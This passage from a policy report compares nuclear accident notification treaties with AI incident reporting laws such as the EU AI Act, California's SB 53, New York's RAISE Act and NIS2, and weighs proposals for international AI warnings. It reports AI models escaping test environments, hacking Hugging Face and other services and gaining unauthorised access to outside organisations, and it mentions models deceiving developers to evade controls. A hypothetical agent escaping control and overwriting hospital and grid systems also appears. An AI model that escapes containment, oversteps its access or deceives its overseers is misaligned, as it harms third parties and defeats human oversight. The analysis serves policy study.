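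The fifth state would prefer to stay out and benefit from everyone else's cuts. Gilligan removes this temptation by assuming that one refusal from an invited state blocks the whole treaty until the next round of bargaining. He admits that real treaties seldom work this way. The Convention, for instance, could enter into force without most states, so a state that wanted to avoid its duties could decline to join.

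He also accepts that the trade-off exists where members need a single policy, as with the EU's common external tariff and its currency. Nuclear notification is partly like this, because the Convention's negotiators had to agree on one trigger for everyone. A smaller group might have agreed on a wider one.

But the Convention also lets states make further agreements, so Sweden could promise Finland an earlier warning without first persuading the Soviet Union to do the same. Such side agreements let duties vary between states, roughly as Gilligan proposes.

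Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes a choice between two kinds of waste. A multilateral agreement offers every state the same terms, however hard it is for that state to comply. Bilateral agreements can fit each case, but states have to negotiate many of them.

### What 211 treaties show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many states had ratified each treaty by 2006, allowing for its subject and how long it had been open. To measure depth, they recorded whether each treaty's text contained particular features, rather than giving it a single score.

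| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Assistance for any member | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Precise targets seem to deter governments, but monitoring and enforcement do not. This fits poorly with the simple version of the trade-off, since monitoring and enforcement should worry a state that expects to break its promises.

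The result may have a less encouraging explanation. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement provision, and they acknowledge that many such provisions may have little effect. They could also study only completed treaties. If governments dropped demanding terms during negotiations to avoid losing reluctant states, or gave up on a treaty altogether, the sample would hide part of the trade-off. The very large figure for assistance probably has a similar problem, because negotiators are more likely to offer aid in treaties that need developing countries as members.

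With those cautions, the study suggests that states would be reluctant to ratify a notification treaty improved with a numerical dose threshold or a one-hour deadline, because these resemble the specific targets that reduce ratification. Paying for detectors and training may encourage states to join, since it resembles the assistance that increases ratification.

### Penalties for staying outside

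A club could try to grow by making it more expensive for countries to stay outside. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes this for carbon emissions, where each country gains if others pay for the cuts. In a simple version of the model, ten identical countries acting alone set an average carbon price of only a tenth of the efficient level. Voluntary coalitions help little, because each new member raises the price the coalition wants to charge, which makes leaving more tempting. The ten countries end up in five pairs, and the price reaches a fifth of the efficient level.

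Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members set a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract most countries if the required carbon price was no more than about $50. He calls the tariff an *external* penalty because it comes from trade. An internal penalty would use only climate policies, as when members cut their emissions less to punish a member that cheats.

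The type of trade measure matters a lot. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) find that adding even the best-designed carbon border taxes to existing tariffs achieves only 3.4% of what is possible. According to *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments*, a summary of this research, penalties like those of a climate club can do much more.

One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little loss to themselves. A warning system can't easily meet this condition, because the obvious penalty, withholding warnings, would endanger foreign civilians in order to punish their government. Members that belong to the Convention would also break their duty to notify affected states. The penalty would be fairly weak too, since news of an evacuation soon crosses borders.

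The threat of withholding warnings is also weakest against the governments that matter most. A secretive state with many reactors has more to lose by reporting its own accidents than by not hearing about other states'. Serious accidents are so rare that a state that concealed one might not need a warning from others for decades.

Routine data are easier to use as an incentive, as EURDEP's exchange of readings shows. The EU's yearly reviews of membership candidates, which cover the ECURIE agreement, come close to an external penalty. Neither incentive has much influence on a large country that has its own detectors and does not want to join the EU.

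### A simple model of coverage

If a club cannot make outsiders join, its value depends heavily on how much of the danger comes from its members. Bourany (2024) describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a small group of countries may cut its own emissions deeply without reducing the global total enough.

For nuclear warnings, let *s* be the share of accident risk inside the club. Let *d* be the chance of a timely warning from a state with deep duties, *t* the chance from a state with the thin duties of a universal treaty, and *b* the chance from a state with no duty at all. The overall chance of a timely warning is then:

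- **club alone:** *sd* + (1 − *s*)*b*
- **universal treaty alone:** *t*
- **both together:** *sd* + (1 − *s*)*t*

Nobody has measured these quantities. As an illustration, suppose *s* = 0.3, *d* = 0.9, *t* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2. The club alone gives 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, the treaty alone gives 0.50, and the two together give 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62.

The club alone beats the treaty alone only if *s* is greater than (*t* − *b*)/(*d* − *b*), which here is 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. The numerator is the treaty's depth and the denominator is the club's, where depth, as Downs and colleagues use the term, is how far an agreement changes what states would have done anyway. A club with twice the treaty's depth must therefore contain more than half of the risk to beat it.

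| Assumptions | Club alone | Treaty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values above | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The treaty changes little (*t* = 0.3) | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The club contains most of the risk (*s* = 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

As long as *d* > *t* > *b*, having both the treaty and the club is best. With the original values, adding the club to an existing treaty raises the chance of a warning by 0.12, while adding the treaty to an existing club raises it by 0.21. If Pelzer is right that the treaty brings warnings only from states that would have given them anyway, then *t* equals *b*, and even a tiny club raises the chance of a warning more than the treaty does.

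### What the model leaves out

The formula for both together assumes that the club does not weaken the treaty. But officials who spend their time on the club's exercises and software may neglect the wider system, and governments that feel safe inside a club may stop pressing outsiders to do better. With the illustrative values, the combination would be worse than the treaty alone only if the club reduced the chance of a warning from outsiders from 0.5 to below about 0.33, which would be a large but not impossible effect.

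False alarms are another drawback, and deep duties probably produce more of them. If governments begin to ignore the club's warnings, *d* overstates how useful those warnings are. Suppose governments act on every warning under the treaty but on only half of those from the club. The club's 0.9 then falls to 0.45 in effect, slightly less than the treaty's 0.5. The Krško alert in 2008 also showed that a false alarm can embarrass the sender, which may lower *d* itself the next time.

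The model holds *d* fixed as the club grows, but the argument about depth and breadth is over whether *d* would stay fixed. Suppose the club doubled its share of the risk to 0.6 while the treaty stayed in place. The expansion would raise the overall chance of a warning only if *d* stayed above 0.7. If the newcomers insisted on weaker duties for everyone and *d* fell to 0.6, that chance would drop from 0.62 to 0.56. Gilligan argues that giving newcomers lighter duties of their own would avoid this.

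*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones. The Convention is broad and fairly shallow, but it has lasted for forty years. Perhaps it has survived because it requires so little of its members in years without an accident.

Finally, the model includes where accidents happen but not who receives the warning. A club may serve its own members very well while a downwind country outside it gets no warning, so the 0.41 figure for the club alone overstates the club's value to that country.

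### Chernobyl as a test

An agreement among Western European states in 1986 would not have bound the Soviet Union, however demanding its rules. For the Chernobyl accident, its members would have had to rely on *b*, and the Soviet government stayed silent.

Such a club could still have helped its members indirectly. If Sweden had belonged and the rules had required members to report abnormal readings, as the later Nordic agreements do, the other members would have heard from Sweden on the morning of 28 April. The warning would have been useful in countries the cloud had not yet reached, but it would have come about two days after the explosion.

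The Soviet Union did belong to the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, which had issued its own notification criteria in 1984. It still did not warn Poland, a neighbour and fellow member. The criteria required notification only at high dose levels, so the Soviet Union may not have broken them. Including a state with a dangerous reactor in an agreement is therefore not enough if the threshold for notification is too high or the state's government ignores its duty.

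Pelzer doubts that the Convention would have done better. But the Soviet Union accepted the Convention's trigger afterwards, and it did not agree to an earlier trigger even with Finland. For Soviet reactors, the realistic choice in 1987 was probably between a limited duty to notify and no duty at all. This is the strongest historical argument for having a universal treaty as well as a deeper agreement among a few states.

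The next accident on a similar scale, at Fukushima in 2011, also happened outside any European club. Two severe accidents are too few to estimate *s*, but they suggest that a group of friendly neighbours may contain only a modest share of the worst risks. Ukraine's entry into ECURIE will increase that share, but the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant and the reactors in Russia will stay outside.

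## AI incident reporting duties compared with the nuclear ones

By the end of 2026, the European Union and a few American states had laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, nearly always to a regulator. The nuclear agreements govern what one government must tell another, and mostly leave each country to arrange how it hears from its own reactor operators. For AI, lawmakers have built much of the domestic part of a warning system, but a government that receives a report seldom has to pass it on to other governments.

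### Which EU duties apply now

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers *high-risk AI systems*, which are classed mainly by their purpose, such as prioritising emergency patients, scoring credit or keeping an electricity supply safe. Article 55 covers the most capable *general-purpose models*, such as those behind the leading chatbots. The Act describes these models as having "systemic risk".

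Only Article 55 has much effect today. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

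Article 73, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, has applied since 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone it. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are not yet in force, so a company that did not report an incident today would have a good argument that it was not required to.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce it until August 2026.

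### Trigger and deadlines

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition does not cover near misses. The Commission's 2021 proposal also included incidents that "might have led" to such harm, but the final text omits those words. It therefore would not require a report if an AI model came close to disabling a power grid but someone stopped it in time. The Convention, by contrast, requires a warning when a release is only likely, and Sweden and Finland must warn each other about some events that lead only to a higher state of alert.

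The deadlines in Article 73 depend on the harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the company that provides the system must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. The company may send an incomplete report first, much as a state can send a brief first notice through ECURIE.

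Article 73 also requires the company to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause of the incident. Neither the Convention nor Decision 87/600 has a rule like this, because their purpose is to warn people, not to preserve evidence.

For general-purpose models the Act gives no number of days. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces it, the duty is to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that companies can sign and then use to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its limits run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

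| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

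When these time limits start matters as much as how long they are. Operators at the Krško plant could see that their reactor was losing coolant, but a hospital whose records have vanished may need days to work out that an AI model deleted them. Under the Code, the time limit starts only when the company knows that its model did this.

Even the shorter limits are slow by nuclear standards. Belgium's late alert about Fleurus reached the Commission less than a week after the release began, well within a 15-day deadline. But the AI deadlines serve a different purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an "early warning system" that lets regulators spot harmful patterns and risky products early. Two weeks may be soon enough to recall a biased credit-scoring tool, but it is much too long if the same model is running in thousands of other organisations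 and could do the same damage there the next day.

The draft deals with one likely delay by having an organisation that uses a high-risk system take over the provider's reporting duties if the provider doesn't answer it within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

### Where a report goes next

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, national authorities must "immediately" notify the Commission of any serious incident. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to an ECURIE alert, and it is stricter in one respect, because a government must notify even if it takes no protective measures.

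Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention warning other member states, but it refers to a 2019 regulation on product checks. Under that regulation, authorities send notices through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, and the Commission forwards them to every member state. A German report about a faulty AI system should therefore reach Poland. Nobody has yet tested this route with a serious AI incident, and the system mostly handles goods such as toys and phone chargers, for which a delay of a few days makes little difference.

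The 2026 amendments added another reporting route, which serves affected countries less well. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the company usually reports to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the Office must then promptly inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. For several large American companies, that is Ireland. If one of their systems failed in a German emergency department, the AI Office would have to inform Ireland but not Germany. It could also inform Germany, because the Act's confidentiality rules expressly allow warnings. Decision 87/600, however, requires direct notice to the member states that an emergency is likely to affect, and the amendments could easily have included the same requirement.

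Article 79 also requires a national authority to inform all the other member states when it finds that a system breaks the rules beyond that authority's own territory. The authority has to evaluate the system first, so the duty is more like issuing a product recall notice than an emergency alert.

Under Article 55, the company reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but the article does not require anyone to forward the report. The Act allows but does not require the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU who have agreed to protect it.

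### The first reports under Article 55

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

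Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and according to Constantin, some lawyers say this means the Act doesn't cover testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Article 55 gives some support to a broad reading of the Act, because it requires companies to assess risks that stem from a model's *development* as well as from its use. But the exemption is worded plainly, and a court could well apply it to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

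This would be like exempting research reactors from nuclear notification duties. The Convention covers them, since a release is equally dangerous whether or not the reactor produces electricity for sale.

The severity threshold is also unclear. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident. According to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly. If the researchers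 were right about RubyGems but the agents did no lasting damage, that reading may even be correct, and the problem would then lie more in the definition than in OpenAI's conduct.

The news came from outsiders, as it did after Chernobyl. But AI regulators have nothing like Sweden's radiation detectors or EURDEP. Most of the evidence of what a model did is in the logs of the company that runs it, and outsiders see only the traces the model leaves on other people's systems. Whether anyone notices those traces depends on luck and on who is looking.

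The AI Office can demand answers. According to Constantin, it judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. By November the Commission was asking them how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A nuclear notification gives the place of an accident among its first items, whereas the Commission had to ask for it months later and so does not yet have a warning system for AI incidents.

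A needless report can also embarrass a company, as the Krško alert embarrassed Slovenia. The Commission has tried to make companies less wary of reporting. Its template for incidents with general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal duty of this kind, so the rules come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent threat to life, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

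Most of California's triggers require even graver harm than the EU's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists a catastrophic risk that materialises and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The Assembly's analysis defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model counts only if someone is hurt as a result. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified on any of these grounds.

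However, SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No one has to be harmed first. This is the closest any of these AI laws comes to the Nordic rule that a raised alert level is enough to require notification.

The report can be very short. According to the text published by CounselStack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The last item shows that California's reporting duty also covers what happens inside the laboratory. But the list does not include how the incident may develop or what others can do to protect themselves, both of which a state must report under Decision 87/600 as far as it can.

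Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law and set civil penalties for companies that do not comply. CalMatters (2025) adds that even the copies legislators and the governor see may leave out what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents that companies and members of the public report to it. Letting the public report incidents is a modest form of independent monitoring, and it might have suited the researchers who found the RubyGems activity.

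The state may pass a report to the federal government but has no duty to do so, and the law does not name foreign governments as recipients. This is partly because the Constitution leaves foreign relations to the federal government, but no federal law requires that government to warn anyone either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of California's limit. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law starts on the same day. It mainly adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, which may reveal whether a company has overlooked incidents, though long after a warning would have been useful. Under both laws, as under California's, reports stay with the state that receives them.

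### NIS2, a closer relative of ECURIE

The EU already requires faster reporting of cybersecurity incidents. NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and cloud computing. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must send its national authority or cyber response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

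The first message needs little information, mainly whether someone may have caused the incident deliberately and whether it could affect other countries, where applicable. The authority should reply within 24 hours if possible, with initial feedback and, on request, advice. An incident is significant if it has caused *or could cause* severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, so near misses can count.

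Unlike the American laws and Article 55, NIS2 also requires states to notify each other. Where appropriate, and in particular when an incident concerns two or more member states, the national authority must inform the other affected states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "without undue delay". Each state has a single point of contact for this, much like the contact points in the nuclear system. National response teams also watch for threats themselves and may scan publicly accessible systems for weaknesses, so they do not depend entirely on what companies tell them.

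NIS2 requires notice only to affected member states, whereas the Commission relays an ECURIE alert to all of them. The words "where appropriate" leave the sender some discretion, and countries outside the EU have no right to a warning. The organisation that suffers the incident must report it, but it may know only that its servers have failed, not that an AI model was responsible. NIS2 covers an AI company only if it also belongs to a listed sector, for instance as a cloud provider. The Commission's proposed changes to NIS2 are still under negotiation.

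| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | First recipient | Duty to warn other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Convention** | A release that may cross a border and matter there | "Forthwith" | IAEA and states that may be affected | Yes |
| **Decision 87/600** | Widespread protective measures | "Forthwith" | Commission and affected member states | Yes, all member states |
| **AI Act, Article 73** | Serious harm from a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Usually the authority where it happened | Through the Commission and the product alert system |
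| **AI Act, Article 55** | Serious incident with a highly capable model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | None |
| **SB 53** | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| **RAISE Act** | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State | None |
| **NIS2** | Actual or possible severe disruption or damage | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National authority or response team | Yes, affected member states |

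### A common form without a duty

Governments that wanted to exchange AI incident reports would need to understand each other's reports. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The Commission has tried to align its draft guidance on Article 73 with this framework.

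The framework serves roughly the same purpose for AI as the IRIX format does for nuclear emergencies, but it lacks IRIX's rules for sending reports between computer systems. It requires no one to report and has no contact points. Its criteria are better suited to comparing and counting incidents afterward than to giving a warning in the first hours, when an official may be able to fill in only a handful of the criteria.

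### One incident in three countries

Suppose a Californian company sells an AI agent that maintains its customers' computer networks. The company has more than $500 million in revenue, has signed the Code of Practice and has its EU representative in Ireland. It releases an update region by region. At noon in Berlin on Monday 1 March 2027, the updated agents escape the company's control and begin overwriting the systems they maintain. A German hospital loses its records, and a patient is injured as a result. A Polish electricity distributor loses control of its substations. The company learns of its model's role within the hour. The update reaches a water company in Brazil on Wednesday afternoon.

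If everyone waits as long as the law allows, the warnings go out as follows:

- **Tuesday 2 March, noon.** The German hospital and the Polish distributor send their early warnings under NIS2. Once the two national authorities realise that the incidents are connected, they must inform each other and ENISA. If lives are still at risk, the company must by now have told an appropriate authority under California's law.
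- **Wednesday 3 March, noon.** The company reports to the AI Office under the Code, if it accepts that the disruption in Poland was serious and irreversible. If the distributor has restored control, the company could call the event a cybersecurity breach and wait until Saturday.
- **Wednesday 3 March, afternoon.** The agents start overwriting the Brazilian company's systems.
- **Thursday 4 March, noon.** The hospital and the distributor send their fuller notifications, and the company reports to New York.
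- **Tuesday 16 March.** The company reports to California, because it lost control of a model and someone was hurt.

Two European governments would know of the danger more than a day before it reached Brazil, and the AI Office might know a few hours before. None of them would have to tell Brazil, and neither would New York or California. The water company could have avoided the damage by switching off the agent, so even a one-line message on Tuesday would have been enough. The water company might still get a warning, because the AI company has a commercial reason to warn its customers, response teams in different countries often talk informally, and a hospital failure would make the news. But neighbouring states relied on the same kinds of luck before 1986.

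Spain would be only slightly better placed. If the update had not yet reached Spain, it would not be an affected member state, and NIS2 would not oblige Germany or Poland to inform it. A German ECURIE alert would reach Spain whether or not Spain was affected.

The postponed part of the AI Act would change this a little from December 2027. If the Polish agent counted as a safety component of the electricity supply, the company would normally have to report to the Polish authority within two days, and Poland would have to notify the Commission immediately. But companies that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws would need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Brazil's position would stay the same.

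The United States and Brazil are both parties to the Convention, so the United States would have had to notify Brazil of a comparable accident at an American reactor. New York State is the first American authority certain to hear of this incident, and it hears on Thursday, a day after the pumps in Brazil have stopped.

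## Regional, bilateral and universal designs for AI incident notification

The Brazilian water company in that example got no warning because no government was obliged to warn Brazil. In the autumn of 2026, politicians put forward three arrangements that could eventually change this. The UN Secretary-General asked for a worldwide framework, France gathered a group of willing states and companies, and the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel. These correspond roughly to the Convention, ECURIE and the bilateral agreements, but none of the new arrangements yet obliges one government to warn another.

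### How an AI incident differs from a radioactive release

A reactor has a fixed location, and the weather limits which countries a release can reach in the first day, so officials can work out which states are likely to be affected. An escaped AI model can reach almost any computer on the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models hacked four unnamed services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody could have listed the places at risk beforehand. If a faulty model is already on sale, the developer's customer list helps identify who is at risk, but a model that escapes during training has no customers.

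For AI incidents, a duty to warn "states that may be affected" could mean warning nearly every state, or the sender may be unable to identify any. ECURIE's relay to every member therefore suits AI better than the Convention's selective notice. Regional agreements are also much less useful for AI. Sweden gave Denmark the Barsebäck files because the plant was 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, but a country's distance from a Californian data centre doesn't determine its exposure to an AI incident there.

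The sources of risk are also more concentrated for AI, since many countries run nuclear power plants but the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Connecting every pair of the UN's 193 members would take 18,528 bilateral agreements. If the United States and China signed agreements with each other and with every other member, 383 would be enough to cover the leading developers. Most of the other members would have few incidents to report in return. Denmark was in the same position with Sweden, but it had a grievance that Sweden wanted to settle, which these states might not have.

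An AI incident is also easier to conceal than a nuclear accident, because there is no equivalent of Europe's radiation detectors for a model that has escaped its controls. The traces it leaves on other people's machines may look like ordinary hacking, and an incident confined to the developer's network may leave no trace outside it. Victims, independent researchers and employees can reveal some incidents, but they do not provide hourly readings as the detectors do.

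An AI agent that breaks into a foreign ministry's network looks like espionage. Nuclear officials seldom face this problem, because radioactive iodine drifting over a border from a reactor is hard to mistake for an attack. An AI incident warning would be meant partly to tell the other government that the break-in was an accident, but a government that had ordered the break-in would want to send the same message.

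Finally, the contents of a warning can do damage. Knowing the height of a radioactive plume doesn't help anyone cause another accident, but a description of how an agent got into a network may reveal a flaw that other networks still have. It may also show competitors or foreign armed forces what the model can do. Decision 87/600 partly addresses this problem by letting a state withhold details for national security, though the state must still send the first notice. An AI equivalent could begin with the product's name, the time and what to switch off, although even this would show a skilled attacker where to look. The method could follow in a later message to fewer recipients.

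### Would OpenAI's September incident have required a warning?

The members of any agreement have to decide which events they will report. A recent case shows why that choice matters. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes the event as a second escape from a secure test environment and notes that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient.

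OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. It also says that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Suppose that the model did no damage while it was online, and that the United States had been bound by an AI version of each nuclear trigger. The results would have been as follows, with the July incident for comparison:

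| Trigger | September: limited internet access | July: five services hacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible harm across a border**, as in the Convention | Arguable on the first day, and no once OpenAI knew there was no damage | Yes, if the harm could have mattered in another state |
| **Widespread measures to protect the public**, as in Decision 87/600 | No | No, unless a government took such measures |
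| **Abnormal event and raised preparedness**, as between Denmark and Sweden | Yes | Yes |

#### Harm across a border

The Convention's border condition would exclude almost nothing here, since any internet connection can cross a border. Notification would therefore depend on whether the event *could* matter for safety in another state. On the first day, OpenAI could hardly have known everything the model had done, and its models had hacked five services two months earlier. A cautious official would have sent a warning, while one who waited for the company's analysis might have found a few days later that there was no longer anything to report. Investigating computer logs can also take much longer than getting another weather forecast.

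#### Measures taken

Decision 87/600 requires notification only when a government decides to act to protect its public. OpenAI's pause would not have triggered this requirement because the pause was a company's own precaution, like the evacuation of staff at Forsmark in 1986.

Negotiators could rewrite the trigger so that a developer's pause counted, and the United States would then have owed a warning on 20 September. But the trigger would lose its main advantage, which is that everyone can see an evacuation, because hardly anyone outside a company can see that it has stopped a training run. Pausing is already expensive, and if it also led to awkward reports to foreign governments, a company would have one more reason to keep training. This problem is milder under ECURIE, because few governments would leave a town in danger to avoid notifying the European Commission.

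#### Abnormal events

Under the Danish-Swedish agreement of 1986, a raised alert level inside a plant is enough to require notification. Halting work on a company's most capable models is surely the equivalent. The stricter Finnish-Swedish wording also requires that the event may have effects outside the facility. It would probably have required notification too, because a model with internet access can act outside the laboratory.

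A foreign government that received the notice could have watched its networks for unusual traffic and asked questions, but it would have had no equivalent of iodine tablets to hand out. It might also have received many such notices. ECURIE has had two publicly known alerts in nearly forty years, while OpenAI alone paused training twice in one summer. If every pause at every large developer produced an urgent message, duty officers would soon stop treating them as urgent. ECURIE's members dealt with this problem after Krško by reporting minor events as information messages, and an AI notification system with a Nordic trigger would need a similar category from the start.

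In any case, the United States could have warned others only if it knew. No federal law required OpenAI to tell it.

### A worldwide framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made his proposal on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another and not face the same dangers alone.

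Guterres argued for including every country mainly on grounds of fairness. He said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, and that they are unequally equipped to deal with its dangers (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

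The AI risk management framework that the UN chief has called for is a much larger project than a notification treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as possible starting points, but not warnings to other states.

A year is short for all that, though it might be enough for notification alone. Governments drafted and adopted the Convention in about four months, but a disaster had just happened, they already had written guidelines, and the IAEA already existed and could receive notifications. AI negotiators have none of these advantages to the same degree. Guterres pointed to two UN bodies that could help. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a say, and a scientific panel gives them all the same evidence. A warning system also needs an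 office staffed around the clock.

The nuclear record supports only part of his argument. States did want to learn from one another's near misses, but they used the IAEA's Incident Reporting System for this and kept it separate from emergency warnings. A warning can't wait for a proper investigation, as lessons can. If a single system for reporting AI incidents handled both, officials might delay an urgent warning until they could explain the cause.

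The Convention obliges states to report accidents but places no obligations on the companies that build or run reactors. It therefore doesn't support Guterres's further claim to the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments held their makers to account.

The practical benefits of a universal AI treaty are a better argument for it than fairness alone. Unlike fallout, the effects of an AI incident do not depend on the wind, so any country might need a warning, and only a treaty open to all could give Brazil, Kenya and Spain the same right to one. It could also require the two states where the leading developers are based to give warnings. Even a light duty on those two states would probably produce more warnings than a demanding duty on states with few large developers. A light duty would also make it easier to protect secrets, because a government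 can more safely tell 190 others which product to disconnect than how the product failed.

The obvious obstacle is the American president, Donald Trump. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that he warned of harm to innovation, while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, wanted AI to remain under human control. Negotiators could copy the Convention's rule that three states are enough to bring the treaty into force, but without the United States the treaty would not achieve much of its purpose.

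Trump objected to rules that would restrict the technology, however, and a notification treaty need not do that. The Convention sets no rules for building reactors. Trump's government had proposed an incident channel to China two months before, so it evidently sees some value in warnings. Washington might therefore accept a narrow treaty even though it rejects Guterres's whole package, since testing and independent oversight look much more like regulation. This is guesswork about one administration, and the treaty would still face Norbert Pelzer's complaint that the Convention binds only the willing. A government that called its own AI incident insignificant would usually go unchallenged, since there would be no detectors to show otherwise.

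### The Paris Call

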